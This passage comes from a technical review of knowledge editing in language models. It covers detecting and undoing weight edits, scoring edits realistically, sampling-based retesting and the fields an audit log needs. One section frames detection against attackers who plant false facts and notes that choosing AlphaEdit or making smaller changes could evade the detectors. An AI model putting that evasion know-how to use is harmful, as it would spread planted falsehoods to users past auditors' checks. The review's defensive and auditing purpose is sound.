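2. The software puts one copy into the model and gives the model five invented tokens as input. Their vectors are random at the start and stay the same throughout.
3. It trains the layer's other weights so that the model outputs the new answer of the edit in that copy.
4. It repeats this with the other copies.
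5. The auditor inserts the suspect matrix, and the model outputs the new answer.

The input never changes, so the model can find the right answer only by using the inserted matrix. Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope on 600 matrices whose edits covered 20 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a company's headquarters. They tested it on 300 other edits with the same relations and 330 edits with 11 new relations. The table shows the percentage of edits for which it produced the right answer. "Corrected ROME" is Gupta and colleagues' version of ROME.

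| Model | ROME, same relations | ROME, new relations | Corrected ROME, same relations | Corrected ROME, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

EditScope also recovered more than 99 percent of MEND's answers on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For MEMIT, it recovered 91 percent on Qwen2.5 and 66 percent on Mistral. But for AlphaEdit, it recovered only 1.9 percent on GPT-2 XL and 2.8 percent on Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high scores to overconfidence, since ROME makes the new answer far more probable than necessary. They think AlphaEdit avoids this, which makes its new answers less prominent in the weights.

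For the Streeting edit, EditScope would ideally return "Wes Streeting", but the auditor still wouldn't know which question produces that answer. A second classifier can help by predicting the relation from a compressed version of the matrix. With five possible relations, it was right about 90 percent of the time on GPT-2 XL, 92 percent on GPT-J and 79 percent on Llama 3. With 30 relations, its accuracy fell to 65, 57 and 27 percent, though guessing would be right less than 4 percent of the time.

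The auditor also has to know which layer to examine. The layer edited by ROME is easy to identify in GPT-2 XL because most rows of the weight change point in the same direction, which makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike. Their average similarity rose to between 60 and 200 times its original value. In Llama 3, about half the rows moved one way and half the opposite way, so the similarity did not noticeably increase.

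EditScope's 600 training matrices were all made from the unedited matrix, but a company that had that matrix could subtract it from the suspect one to find the edit. Without it, the company would have to make the training edits on top of the unknown edit, and the accuracy figures do not cover that case. The tests also used only one edit per matrix, whereas a model with a thousand edits has no single new answer to find.

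### Removing the strongest parts of a matrix

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to remove an edit without knowing anything about it. They split the edited matrix by singular value decomposition and delete the few components with the largest singular values. This requires no training or prompts.

The method relies on the edit being stronger than almost everything else in the matrix. If an edit adds 20 to the 3 in the matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal, the strongest part has strength 23, and deleting it removes the edit along with the original 3. If the edit had added only 0.5, the strongest part would still be the original 4, and deleting it would damage the model and leave the edit in place.

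ROME's edits resemble the first case, because ROME makes a single, large rank-one change. On GPT-2 XL, the rows of the strongest part and those of the edit had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. On GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the strongest part and 0.45 for the next. On Llama 3, it was between 0.20 and 0.37 for each of the first four parts, so the edit was spread over several of them.

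The researchers tested the method on 310 single ROME edits. The table shows how often (%) the model's most probable next token after the deletion matched the base model's, and how often it still matched the edited model's.

| Model | Matches base model, one part deleted | Matches base model, best result | Parts deleted for best result | Still matches edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
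| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

Youssef and colleagues chose the best number of parts by comparing the results with the original answers, which an auditor would not have. This matters little for ROME, because deleting 15 parts from any of the four models came within two percentage points of that model's best score.

Matching only the next token is a lenient test. Llama 3 originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and an edit changed this to "soccer". After the edit was deleted, Llama 3 answered "for the New York Jets", which counts as a success because the first token, "for", is the same. In other cases the edit disappeared but the old answer did not return. Llama 3 gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canada before the edit, Belgium after it, and the United States after the deletion.

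The deletion brought the model's predictions on the edited prompts much closer to the original ones. On Llama 3, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, fell from 10.07 to 0.60. The model also did about as well on six language tasks as it had before the deletion. Zhang and colleagues had found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on its strongest directions, so the deletion could have harmed them. Fifteen parts may be too few to matter, since the edited matrix in Llama 3 has up to 4,096.

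Deleting parts of a matrix can also reveal whether somebody edited it. Youssef and colleagues had models continue 100 random Wikipedia passages with 0 to 15 parts of the matrix deleted, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. This test doesn't require a list of suspect facts, but an auditor without the base model would not know the normal average for that matrix and might have to estimate it from neighbouring layers.

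### From one edit to a thousand

MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread each edit over several layers, so the researchers had to delete parts from every edited matrix. They tested single edits, 1,000 edits in one batch, and 1,000 edits in ten successive batches. Each cell gives the highest percentage of original next tokens recovered and the number of parts deleted from each matrix. A dash means no result.

| Editor and model | One edit | 1,000 edits, one batch | 1,000 edits, ten batches |
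|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81 (750 parts) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59 (105 parts) | 59 (125 parts) |
| MEMIT, Mistral | 75 (54 parts) | 67 (490 parts) | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 55 (33 parts) | 47 (1,065 parts) | 49 (565 parts) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81 (475 parts) | 81 (550 parts) | 81 (465 parts) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 64 (2,162 parts) | 63 (1,065 parts) | 62 (1,165 parts) |

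More edits made MEMIT's changes harder to reverse, and the number of parts to delete rose steeply. This is expected, because 1,000 edits can add as many as 1,000 parts to each matrix. The share recovered was similar whether the edits came in one batch or ten.

AlphaEdit's results barely changed with the number of edits, but undoing even one edit required deleting hundreds or thousands of parts. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so the changes do not stand out among the strongest parts. In Llama 3, removing one edit required deleting more than half of the parts in every edited layer. The test of general ability covered only ROME edits with 15 parts deleted, so it does not show whether a model would keep its general ability after the much larger deletions that AlphaEdit requires.

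For a model with a long edit history, the main drawback of this method is that it removes all the edits together. In the prime minister example, it would delete the Streeting edit along with the Starmer edit and the museum's correct hours.

### Removing some edits and keeping the rest

Jiang and colleagues tried to remove selected edits while keeping the others. They assumed that an auditor has already identified the facts to reverse and can write a question about each one, but does not know the original prompts or the other edits.

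Jiang and colleagues' method adjusts the strongest parts instead of deleting them. It multiplies each entry of a part's two direction vectors, u and v, by a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1, and then stretches each vector back to its original length. For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and the gates are 1 and 0.5, multiplying gives (0.6, 0.4), and stretching gives about (0.83, 0.55). The part keeps its strength but points in a different direction. For Llama 3, they put gates on the 512 strongest parts, or about 9.4 million gates per layer.

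Training adjusts the gates to minimise the weighted sum of two losses:

L = λ₁ L_ref + λ₂ L_int

The reference loss, L_ref, measures how much the model's next-token predictions on the selected questions differ from those of a reference model. Because the base model is missing, the reference is the edited model with all of its 512 strongest parts deleted, much as in Youssef and colleagues' method. The intervention loss, L_int, penalizes changes to the layer's output at every token except the last token of the subject's name, where editors such as ROME make their changes. Neither loss includes the edits that should stay, because the auditor does not know them.

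In the main test, which they also used for counter-edits, 50 of 100 edits were to be reversed. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3's answers to paraphrased questions that matched the edited model for kept edits and the base model for reversed ones.

| Original editor | CounterFact, kept | CounterFact, reversed | ZsRE, kept | ZsRE, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 84 | 76 | 87 | 73 |
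| MEMIT | 55 | 59 | 49 | 47 |
| AlphaEdit | 57 | 50 | 49 | 41 |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which often differed by several points. The method worked fairly well for ROME. For MEMIT, it changed the answers for almost half of the CounterFact edits it was supposed to keep and restored only 59 percent of the others. Even so, it was much more selective than the reference model, which kept only 31 percent of the ROME edits and 24 percent of the MEMIT edits.

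The reference model also limits how many old answers can return. On CounterFact, it matched the base model on 79 percent of the reversed facts for ROME and 61 percent for MEMIT, only slightly more than the gated model did. Better gates would therefore help little without a better substitute for the base model.

Simple counter-edits with AlphaEdit often did less damage than the gates. On CounterFact, they kept 7 to 22 percentage points more of Llama 3's other edits and reversed about as many of the selected ones. On ZsRE, the gates did less damage. With Mistral, they kept 93 percent of the other ROME edits and 85 percent of the other MEMIT edits, compared with 77 and 56 percent for counter-edits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that counter-edits do more harm when the same subjects recur, because AlphaEdit has no information about the earlier edits it should protect.

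A counter-edit is usually the better choice for reversing a single unwanted edit. In the clearest example, GPT-J had received 100 CounterFact edits with MEMIT. Reversing one of them with gates left 60 percent of the others unchanged, while a counter-edit left 99 percent unchanged. Both methods restored the old answer in 40 percent of cases.

The results for ROME are also weaker on the exact prompts used for editing. Jiang and colleagues trained the gates on paraphrases, and for Llama 3 the share of reversed facts that matched the base model fell from 76 percent on paraphrases to 46 percent on the original CounterFact prompts. An auditor who checked only paraphrases would overestimate how many edits had been undone.

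Jiang and colleagues take the survival of the other edits as evidence that each edit occupies only a few entries of the strongest parts, which makes different edits easy to separate. But much of that survival depends on the intervention loss. With it, 84 percent of Llama 3's other ROME edits on CounterFact kept their answers, compared with 30 percent without it.

### Selective reversal after 1,000 edits

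An appendix repeats the test with 1,000 edits, of which Jiang and colleagues again reversed 50. They replaced ROME with SimIE, which adjusts ROME's updates so that a series of edits behaves more like a batch. The results for Llama 3, again in percent and on paraphrased questions, were as follows:

| Editor and dataset | Kept, gates | Reversed, gates | Kept, counter-edits | Reversed, counter-edits |
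|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimIE, CounterFact | 63 | 81 | 81 | 80 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 28 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 44 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| SimIE, ZsRE | 78 | 70 | 63 | 75 |
| MEMIT, ZsRE | 38 | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 43 | 46 | 14 | 37 |

For AlphaEdit on CounterFact, withdrawing 50 edits with gates changed the model's answers for about 535 of the 950 it should have kept, while counter-edits changed about 420. If the 50 errors are minor, an operator would probably do better to leave them in place.

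MEMIT may have broken the model before anyone tried to repair it. After 1,000 edits, none of the model's answers to the selected questions matched the base model's, even on paraphrases, whereas 21 percent had matched after 100 CounterFact edits. Counter-edits had almost no effect on the model after 1,000 edits, which explains why 100 percent of the other CounterFact edits survived.

Results were better on GPT-2 XL. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the gates reversed 80 percent of the selected edits and kept 76 percent of the others. Counter-edits reversed 79 percent and kept 89 percent.

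### Recovering the old answer with a prompt

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) proposes MEMENTO, a method that leaves the weights unchanged. It learns a reusable addition to the prompt, either words or vectors, that makes an edited model give its original answers again. The edit stays in the model, so anyone who leaves out the addition still gets the edited answer. But an auditor without the base model could use the recovered answer as the target of a counter-edit, instead of having to estimate what the old answer was.

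### What the methods assume about the editor

Most of this research is about detecting an attacker who plants false facts in a public model, but the experiments use undisguised edits made by standard tools with their usual settings. *Has this Fact been Edited?* assumes that the auditor knows which editor the attacker used, and EditScope is trained and tested on edits from the same editor. AlphaEdit already defeats EditScope, even though its designers wanted to protect existing knowledge, not to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about these detection methods could choose AlphaEdit for that reason, or make smaller changes that do not dominate the matrix.

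The tests of reversal also use models that have just been edited. Later fine-tuning would also change the same matrices, so an auditor who then deleted their strongest parts could remove some of what the model learned from fine-tuning.

Selective reversal also depends on correct detection. If the classifier flags an unedited fact, the software will change the model to "reverse" an edit that was never made. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that detection errors could carry over to the reversal step, but they did not measure the effect. When edits are rare, a high share of flags are likely to be false alarms, so most reversals could be unnecessary.

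An operator who has lost the log is in a better position than the victim of an attack, because the operator may still know which editor was used and on which layers, and can make realistic training examples with the same settings. But even perfect selective reversal would not undo the Streeting edit while leaving the Starmer edit in place. The method identifies an edit by its subject and relation, which are the same for both edits, and it aims to restore the base model's answer. The model would go back to naming Rishi Sunak, and the operator would still have to make a new edit for Burnham.

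## Testing whether a long series of edits still holds

Whatever method the operator uses to remove the Streeting edit, someone has to check that the removal worked and that the other edits still hold. The simplest way is to ask the model questions and score its answers. This behavioural check doesn't require access to the weights, so it works for both weight edits and external edits.

### What to ask the model

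Once Burnham has replaced Streeting, a check of that one edit could look like this:

| What to check | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Andy Burnham |
| Paraphrase | Who is the UK PM? | Andy Burnham |
| Consequence | What is the British prime minister's first name? | Andy |
| Unrelated fact | What is the UK's currency? | The pound |
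| Replaced answer | Is Wes Streeting the prime minister? | No |
| General ability | Standard language tests | Close to the base model's scores |

The operator runs the general tests once for each version of the model and the other checks for every edit in force. When the operator has revoked an edit without replacing it, they still need to check that the model no longer gives the old answer.

An edited model can give the new answer to one question and the old answer to another, so a test needs questions that check whether the old answer has been replaced. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, by Jung, Son and Lim (2026), includes multiple-choice questions that offer the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". After a long series of AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3.1, the model gave the new answer to 60.4 percent of the edited prompts but chose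 it in only 43.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions. Even a perfect score would not prove that the old knowledge is gone because, as *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out, tests of a model's output can't verify whether an edit has replaced the conflicting knowledge inside it.

Measuring general ability also takes more than one test. After the same series of edits with WISE, Llama 3.1's score on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell only from 74.8 to 73.8 percent. But its score on a reading test fell from 50.3 to 12.9 percent, and its score for following instructions from 53.2 to 20.9.

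### What an average leaves out

In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues edited models that take images as well as text. Each edit taught a model to name something it had failed to recognise in a photograph, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. After single edits with GRACE, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-VL answered 99.5 percent of the edited questions correctly but only 2.4 percent of the paraphrases. Its average over seven measures, 46.8 percent, does not show this gap.

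Many answers can also change while the average barely changes. The researchers asked the same model text questions about what the edited items look like, before and after editing. In their sample of 476 answers, 48 went from wrong to right, 61 went from right to wrong and 367 stayed the same, so 109 answers changed but the number of right answers fell by only 13. An operator should therefore compare each answer with the previous answer to the same question, as well as the totals.

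External editors can look stable over a long series of edits because they leave unrelated answers unchanged, a property called locality. GRACE and one version of WISE seemed to hold up better than the other methods as edits accumulated, but Nikandrou and colleagues found that this reflected locality, while edit success and generality declined. *HiEdit* (2026) reports the same pattern in series of 8,000 single edits, where some methods kept unrelated CounterFact answers intact but failed badly at editing. It also gives a separate score for how well the model retains earlier edits.

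### Forgotten edits and edits that never worked

If a model's success rate is 35 percent after a long series of edits, it may have forgotten most of them, or most may never have worked. To distinguish these cases, Nikandrou and colleagues tested the final Qwen3-VL model on the first quarter of the edits and on the last quarter. The table shows the percentage of edited questions the model answered correctly. DPO is a form of fine-tuning that trains the model to prefer the right answer over its earlier wrong one.

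| Method | Earliest quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the link between image and language parts | 8.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 19.2 | 54.4 |
| DPO | 16.8 | 56.8 |
| WISE, choosing its memory by text | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| WISE, choosing its memory by image | 29.6 | 31.2 |

All three fine-tuning methods did much worse on the oldest edits, a clear sign of forgetting. WISE did about equally badly on old and new edits, so the age of the edits doesn't explain its failures. It could store these facts, since its two versions had succeeded on 100 and 83.8 percent of single edits. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that its accumulated edits interfere with one another.

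It is unclear how many edits were in the series behind this table. The main experiment ran to 250 edits, but by then the second and third methods had fallen to almost zero, which doesn't fit the table's scores above 50 percent. Every score is a multiple of 0.8 percent, as it would be for 125 answers, so the figures may come from series of 100 edits in each of the study's five random orders.

To tell whether a WISE edit failed immediately or worked for a while and then stopped, the operator has to test each edit as soon as it is made and again later. Comparing old edits with new ones can't distinguish the two. Jung and colleagues ran repeated tests on Llama 3.1 and found that the model had lost WISE edits, which worked very well at first but much less well after 1,000 edits.

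Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested more often in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 3 in five batches of 20, and retested all the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but declined sharply as others followed, and later batches were less effective from the start. A single test at the end could not have distinguished the loss of earlier edits from the failure of new ones.

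### How the usual scoring inflates success

Yang and colleagues were mainly concerned that the usual tests make edits look far more successful than they would be in real use. Most of these tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words while it predicts each word of the answer. Suppose the right answer is "Andy Burnham", with each name as one token, and the model would answer "Keir Starmer" on its own. It gets the first word wrong, but the test then supplies "Andy" and the model predicts "Burnham". The model scores 50 percent, even though it would have got both words wrong without the test's help.

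Teacher forcing also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. If the correct answer is "Andy Burnham", a model that would write "Andy Burnham resigned yesterday" still gets full marks because the test scores only the first two words.

The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and edited only facts that a model had got wrong. They scored single edits to three models in the usual way and again under realistic conditions. In the realistic test, the model received instructions with the question, wrote its own answer and stopped by itself, and a second language model judged whether the answer was right. Average success fell from 95.6 to 38.9 percent on QAEdit, from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact. The drops on the two older datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, were also large, so the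 new questions were not the main cause.

Yang and colleagues then tested Llama 3 on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing the scoring conditions separately. Their results can be arranged in a table where each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, and "ROME" refers to the version with corrected code.

| Scoring, success in percent | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
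|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| No credit for partly correct answers | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing affected the scores, but letting the model decide when to stop lowered them most for every method except GRACE. After giving the right answer, the edited models often repeated it or added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". GRACE's score fell most when instructions were added, probably because they moved the question's key outside the narrow radius of the stored edit.

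Under realistic conditions, edits made in a long series succeeded much less often than single edits. After 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time, FT-M averaged 40.5 percent success across the three models, and the other methods averaged 2.8 percent. The paper's average of 9.3 percent for the other methods includes FT-M.

### Objections and newer results

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* agrees that teacher forcing inflates scores but objects to letting the model write up to 512 tokens when most target answers have fewer than five. Unedited models that have not been trained to follow instructions also tend to keep writing after an answer, so the edits may not have caused all of the extra text. That text should count when customers read the full answer, but an operator whose software reads only the first few words can ignore it.

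Searching the output for the exact target text can sometimes replace a language model as the judge of answers. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that this search rejected very few correct answers. It saves time on names and dates, though it would miss a correct answer worded differently. The paper also recommends two standard language tests, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, for monitoring general ability during editing.

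Newer editors do better when tested without teacher forcing, but the gap between scores with and without it remains. Jung and colleagues measured both scores for long series of edits on MQuAKE, a dataset of facts and questions that combine them. Their method, GLIME, fine-tunes a few layers while repeating some earlier edits and keeping new changes away from directions that past edits used.

| Model and editor | Success with teacher forcing | Success without it |
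|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1, GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5, GLIME | 95.8 | 77.2 |

GLIME's scores show that a long series of edits can avoid the near-total failure seen in Yang and colleagues' series. If GLIME does not repeat earlier edits, its success rate on Llama 3.1 falls from 83.0 to 65.7 percent. But models edited with GLIME still correctly answered only 18.4 percent of the questions that combine facts, so most edits did not carry over to their consequences.

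The form of the prompt can affect test results as much as the choice of editor. Without teacher forcing, AlphaEdit's edits to Qwen2.5 worked on 38.9 percent of paraphrases, nearly twice the rate for the original prompts. The paraphrases were questions, which a model trained to follow instructions may handle better than the unfinished sentences used as the original prompts.

Some newer tests fix only part of the problem. The test in *HoReN* (2026) lets the model continue from its own words, but still cuts the answer off at the target's length and gives credit for each matching token. Tests of unrelated facts also have problems. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), an unedited Llama 3 received locality scores between 0 and 97.6 percent, depending on the measure and the subset of questions. Because a model can score low even when none of its answers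 have changed, the operator should always record the unedited model's score as a reference.

### Half a million real changes

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, by Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), introduced WikiBigEdit, the dataset later used to test LadderEdit. The researchers compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and extracted facts that were new or had changed. Filtering left 506,035 question-answer pairs across eight time intervals. Before any updates, the five models they tested failed on an average of 82 percent of the questions.

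WikiBigEdit tests a model on the updated facts, paraphrases, unrelated facts, and questions rewritten in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. It also includes two-step questions that leave out the connecting fact. For example, a model that has learned that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod should be able to answer "Who makes the product that the podcast is named after?" None of the tests checks whether a replaced answer has disappeared.

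Thede and colleagues compared ROME, its corrected version, MEMIT and WISE with two simpler approaches, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA. The first three editors collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates it was no better than the unedited model.

The retrieval method stored every question with its answer and added the two closest matches to the prompt. Accuracy was almost perfect on the original questions, 78.6 percent on paraphrases and 66.2 percent on the questions in character, and the time to answer at most doubled. But accuracy on paraphrases of older facts fell with each large batch of new ones, because more irrelevant entries could be retrieved instead of the right one. Retrieval hardly helped with two-step questions, since it found both necessary facts only 10 percent of the time.

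LoRA fine-tuning worked well for the first 100,000 updates, then its performance fell to the unedited model's level or below. Mixing the adapter's weights from before and after each interval slowed learning at first but prevented most of the forgetting. After about 100,000 updates, this version outperformed plain fine-tuning and all the specialised editors.

The comparison predates UltraEdit and StableEdit. *More Edits, More Stable* later tested both on 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3, success rose from 24.9 percent before editing to 69.0 percent with UltraEdit and 72.4 percent with StableEdit. On the questions in character, UltraEdit scored 55.0 percent and StableEdit 60.4 percent. In a shorter series of about 17,000 edits to Mistral, StableEdit raised accuracy on two-step questions from 29.9 to 37.2 percent.

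Weight edits can therefore survive at this scale, which the earlier results had made doubtful. But the scores may be too high. Unedited Mistral scored 39.1 percent, about twice the 18 percent expected if models fail on 82 percent of the questions, so the scoring probably gives partial credit. According to an appendix, such token-matching scores may not fully capture whether an edit has worked. The locality score on Llama 3 also rose from 38.9 to 53.8 percent, so it can't simply measure whether the model kept its original answers.

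### The cost of testing everything

The most thorough routine retests every edit after each new one. For 10,000 edits, this takes

1 + 2 + … + 10,000 = 10,000 × 10,001 / 2 ≈ 50 million checks

At 50 checks per second, the whole routine would take about 11.6 days, or 58 days with five questions per edit instead of one. The 10,000 edits themselves would take only 17 minutes with StableEdit, which makes an edit to Llama 3 in about 0.1 seconds. Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit remains stable for 2 million edits, which would require 2 trillion checks under the same routine.

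Running the full test only after every 100 edits cuts the work to 505,000 checks, which take less than three hours at the same speed. But an edit can then stay broken through as many as 99 further edits before anybody notices.

### What a random sample can find

If 1 percent of the edits are broken, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one broken edit, because the probability that all 300 work is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So if all 300 pass, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the edits are broken.

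But the sample won't find every broken edit. If 100 of 10,000 edits are broken, a sample of 300 contains three of them on average. Even testing 9,900 edits would catch all 100 only about 36 percent of the time.

Repeated sampling is more likely than a single sample to find a particular broken edit. One sample of 300 from 10,000 edits has only a 3 percent chance of including it. If the operator draws a new sample after each edit, the chance of having tested it rises to 95 percent after about 100 rounds (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Over the whole series, this takes about 3 million checks, whereas retesting all edits so far after each new one would take 50 million.

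Sampling is enough when the operator wants to know roughly how many edits still work and a single wrong answer does little harm, as with museum opening hours. Each time, the operator should also test every edit whose failure could be serious, such as a corrected drug dose, and every revoked answer that must not come back.

The sample should also include equal numbers of edits from each part of the series. In Wang and colleagues' series of 10,000 edits to Llama 3, the oldest 500 did about 19 percentage points worse than the average. A random sample of 300 edits would contain only about 15 of those 500, too few to measure their success rate reliably. With 75 edits from each part, a 19-point difference would usually be visible.

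Scoring errors limit what a sample can show. If a language model judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct answers, it produces about three false failures in 300, as many as the real failures in the example. A person should therefore read the answers that fail. For an editor such as GLIME that repeats earlier edits during training, the operator has to keep the test sample out of the repeated edits, or the sample will look better than the other edits.

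### Which edits to test first

A new edit is most likely to damage earlier edits whose keys overlap with its own. If the operator has stored all the keys, calculating the overlaps takes one dot product per earlier edit, which is far quicker than asking the model 10,000 questions. The operator can then test the edits with the largest overlaps first, along with any others about the same subject.

The operator can also use the stored data to check for damage that has built up over many edits. For each earlier edit, the operator multiplies the current matrix W by the stored key k and compares the result with the intended value v. A large difference between Wk and v means the layer no longer returns the output required for that edit. For 10,000 edits and one layer of Llama 3, this takes about 590 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in less than a second.

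This calculation follows from the layer's formula, but the operator still needs to query the model. Its answer may stay right even if the layer's output has shifted, and changes in lower layers can make the stored keys out of date. Checking key overlap also misses some contradictions, such as when one edit gives Jacques a new wife but an earlier edit named him as Marie's husband. The operator can find these by searching the edit log for facts that mention the same people.

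For external edits, the software can list the stored edits closest to the new key, including any whose radius or cluster centre has just changed. The operator should test each one with paraphrases as well as its original question, because paraphrases fall outside first when a radius shrinks.

### When to test everything

Some changes can affect every edit at once, so they require retesting all the edits, not just a sample or those with overlapping keys. These changes include fine-tuning, unlearning, compression and a new routing threshold for an external store. A new system prompt also requires a full test, since adding instructions before the question cut GRACE's success from 99.8 to 41.2 percent, even with teacher forcing.

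Warning signs during normal editing should also trigger a full test of all edits. The operator can set a limit in advance, such as more than three failures in a sample of 300. An unusually large weight change should stop the series immediately, because a single such edit with ROME broke GPT-J. If general ability drops suddenly, the operator should immediately restore the last working version, then start the full test.

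## What a record of edits would have to contain

An operator needs the edit log to identify the last working version before restoring it, and then to list the later edits that the restoration dropped. Someone who had no part in the editing should also be able to use the log, so an outside auditor's questions are a good guide to what it must contain.

### The auditor's questions

An auditor who discovers a wrong answer will want to know what changed, when and in what order, who authorised it, on what evidence, how it was tested, what it replaced and whether the operator can still remove it. Each question leads to a field in the log, and some later operation fails if that field is missing:

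| Field | Contents | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Prompt, subject, relation and new answer | Repeating or retesting the edit |
| Order and time | Position in the series, time of the edit, time it reached users | Replaying the edits, and finding out who received a wrong answer |
| Authority | Who or what requested the edit, and who approved it | Telling an authorised edit from a planted one |
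| Evidence | The source and the date somebody consulted it | Deciding whether the edit was right |
| Replaced answer | The previous answer and the edit it came from | Writing a counter-edit, or checking that a removal worked |
| Dependencies | Earlier edits that were the reason for this one | Finding what else to withdraw |
| Computation | Editing software, layers, random seed, tokenizer, number format, hardware | Getting the same weights again |
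| Removal data | Key and gap, stored weight change, or label in an external store | Subtraction, exact removal or deletion |
| Test results | Questions, full answers and scoring method | Telling a forgotten edit from one that never worked |
| Fingerprints | A short code for the weights before and after | Noticing changes made outside the log |
| Status | In force, replaced or revoked, and by which entry | Knowing which answer a test should expect |

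OneEdit's knowledge graph, TANSAR's register and MeMo's transactions already hold some of the data needed to remove an edit. The store of document memories in *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (Bochkov, 2026) is a useful template for the order and status fields. It records events in an append-only journal and treats publishing an entry and activating it as separate steps. Each run of the model reads a fixed snapshot, which lists the exact version of every entry, so a new entry can't change the answers halfway through a test.

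### One entry from request to revocation

Suppose the pipeline that made Wes Streeting prime minister also applied a rule. The British prime minister is also First Lord of the Treasury, so the pipeline made a second edit to give Streeting that office as well. After the operator has repaired the damage, the log might look like this:

| No. | Date | Change | Reason | Replaced answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
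| 1 | July 2024 | Prime minister: Starmer | Election result | Sunak (base model) | Replaced by 6 |
| 2 | 22 June 2026 | Prime minister: Streeting | News story | Starmer (edit 1) | Revoked by 5 |
| 3 | 22 June 2026 | First Lord: Streeting | Edit 2 | Sunak (base model) | Revoked by 5 |
| 4 | 1 July 2026 | Museum hours | Museum's website | Old hours | In force |
| 5 | 21 July 2026 | Withdraw 2 and 3 | Pipeline misread the story | Streeting (edits 2 and 3) | In force |
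| 6 | 21 July 2026 | Prime minister: Burnham | Appointment on 20 July | Starmer (edit 1) | In force |
| 7 | 21 July 2026 | First Lord: Burnham | Edit 6 | Sunak (base model) | In force |

Edit 2 would have passed every test on 22 June even though the requested answer was wrong, because the tests check only whether the model gives that answer. The evidence field exposes the mistake, since anyone who opens the news story can see that Streeting was backing Burnham.

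On 21 July the operator looks up edit 2, then searches the log for entries made because of it and finds edit 3. Without the dependencies field, the operator might correct the prime minister but leave Streeting as First Lord of the Treasury.

The idea of recording reasons in this way comes from Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979. The program stored each conclusion with its justifications. When a premise was no longer valid, the program traced the conclusions that depended on it and withdrew those that had no other support. Doyle (1983) preferred the term "reason maintenance", which he considered less deceptive. The newer name also suits an edit log, which can show that edit 3 depended on edit 2 but not whether edit 2 was true.

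An edit log should flag dependent edits for a person to review instead of deleting them automatically. Some will have a second source that still supports them. Others replaced an answer that is now also wrong. For example, deleting edit 3 restores the answer "Rishi Sunak", so the operator also needs edit 7.

The museum edit depends on edit 2 only because it came later in the series. Withdrawing edit 2 gives no cause to doubt the museum's hours, though the operator may have to recompute the museum edit and should retest it. The order of the edits is enough to find every dependence of this kind, but not to work out afterwards why each edit was made.

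The revocation is a new entry, and edits 2 and 3 stay in the log to explain the month of wrong answers.

### Why the weights cannot prove a removal

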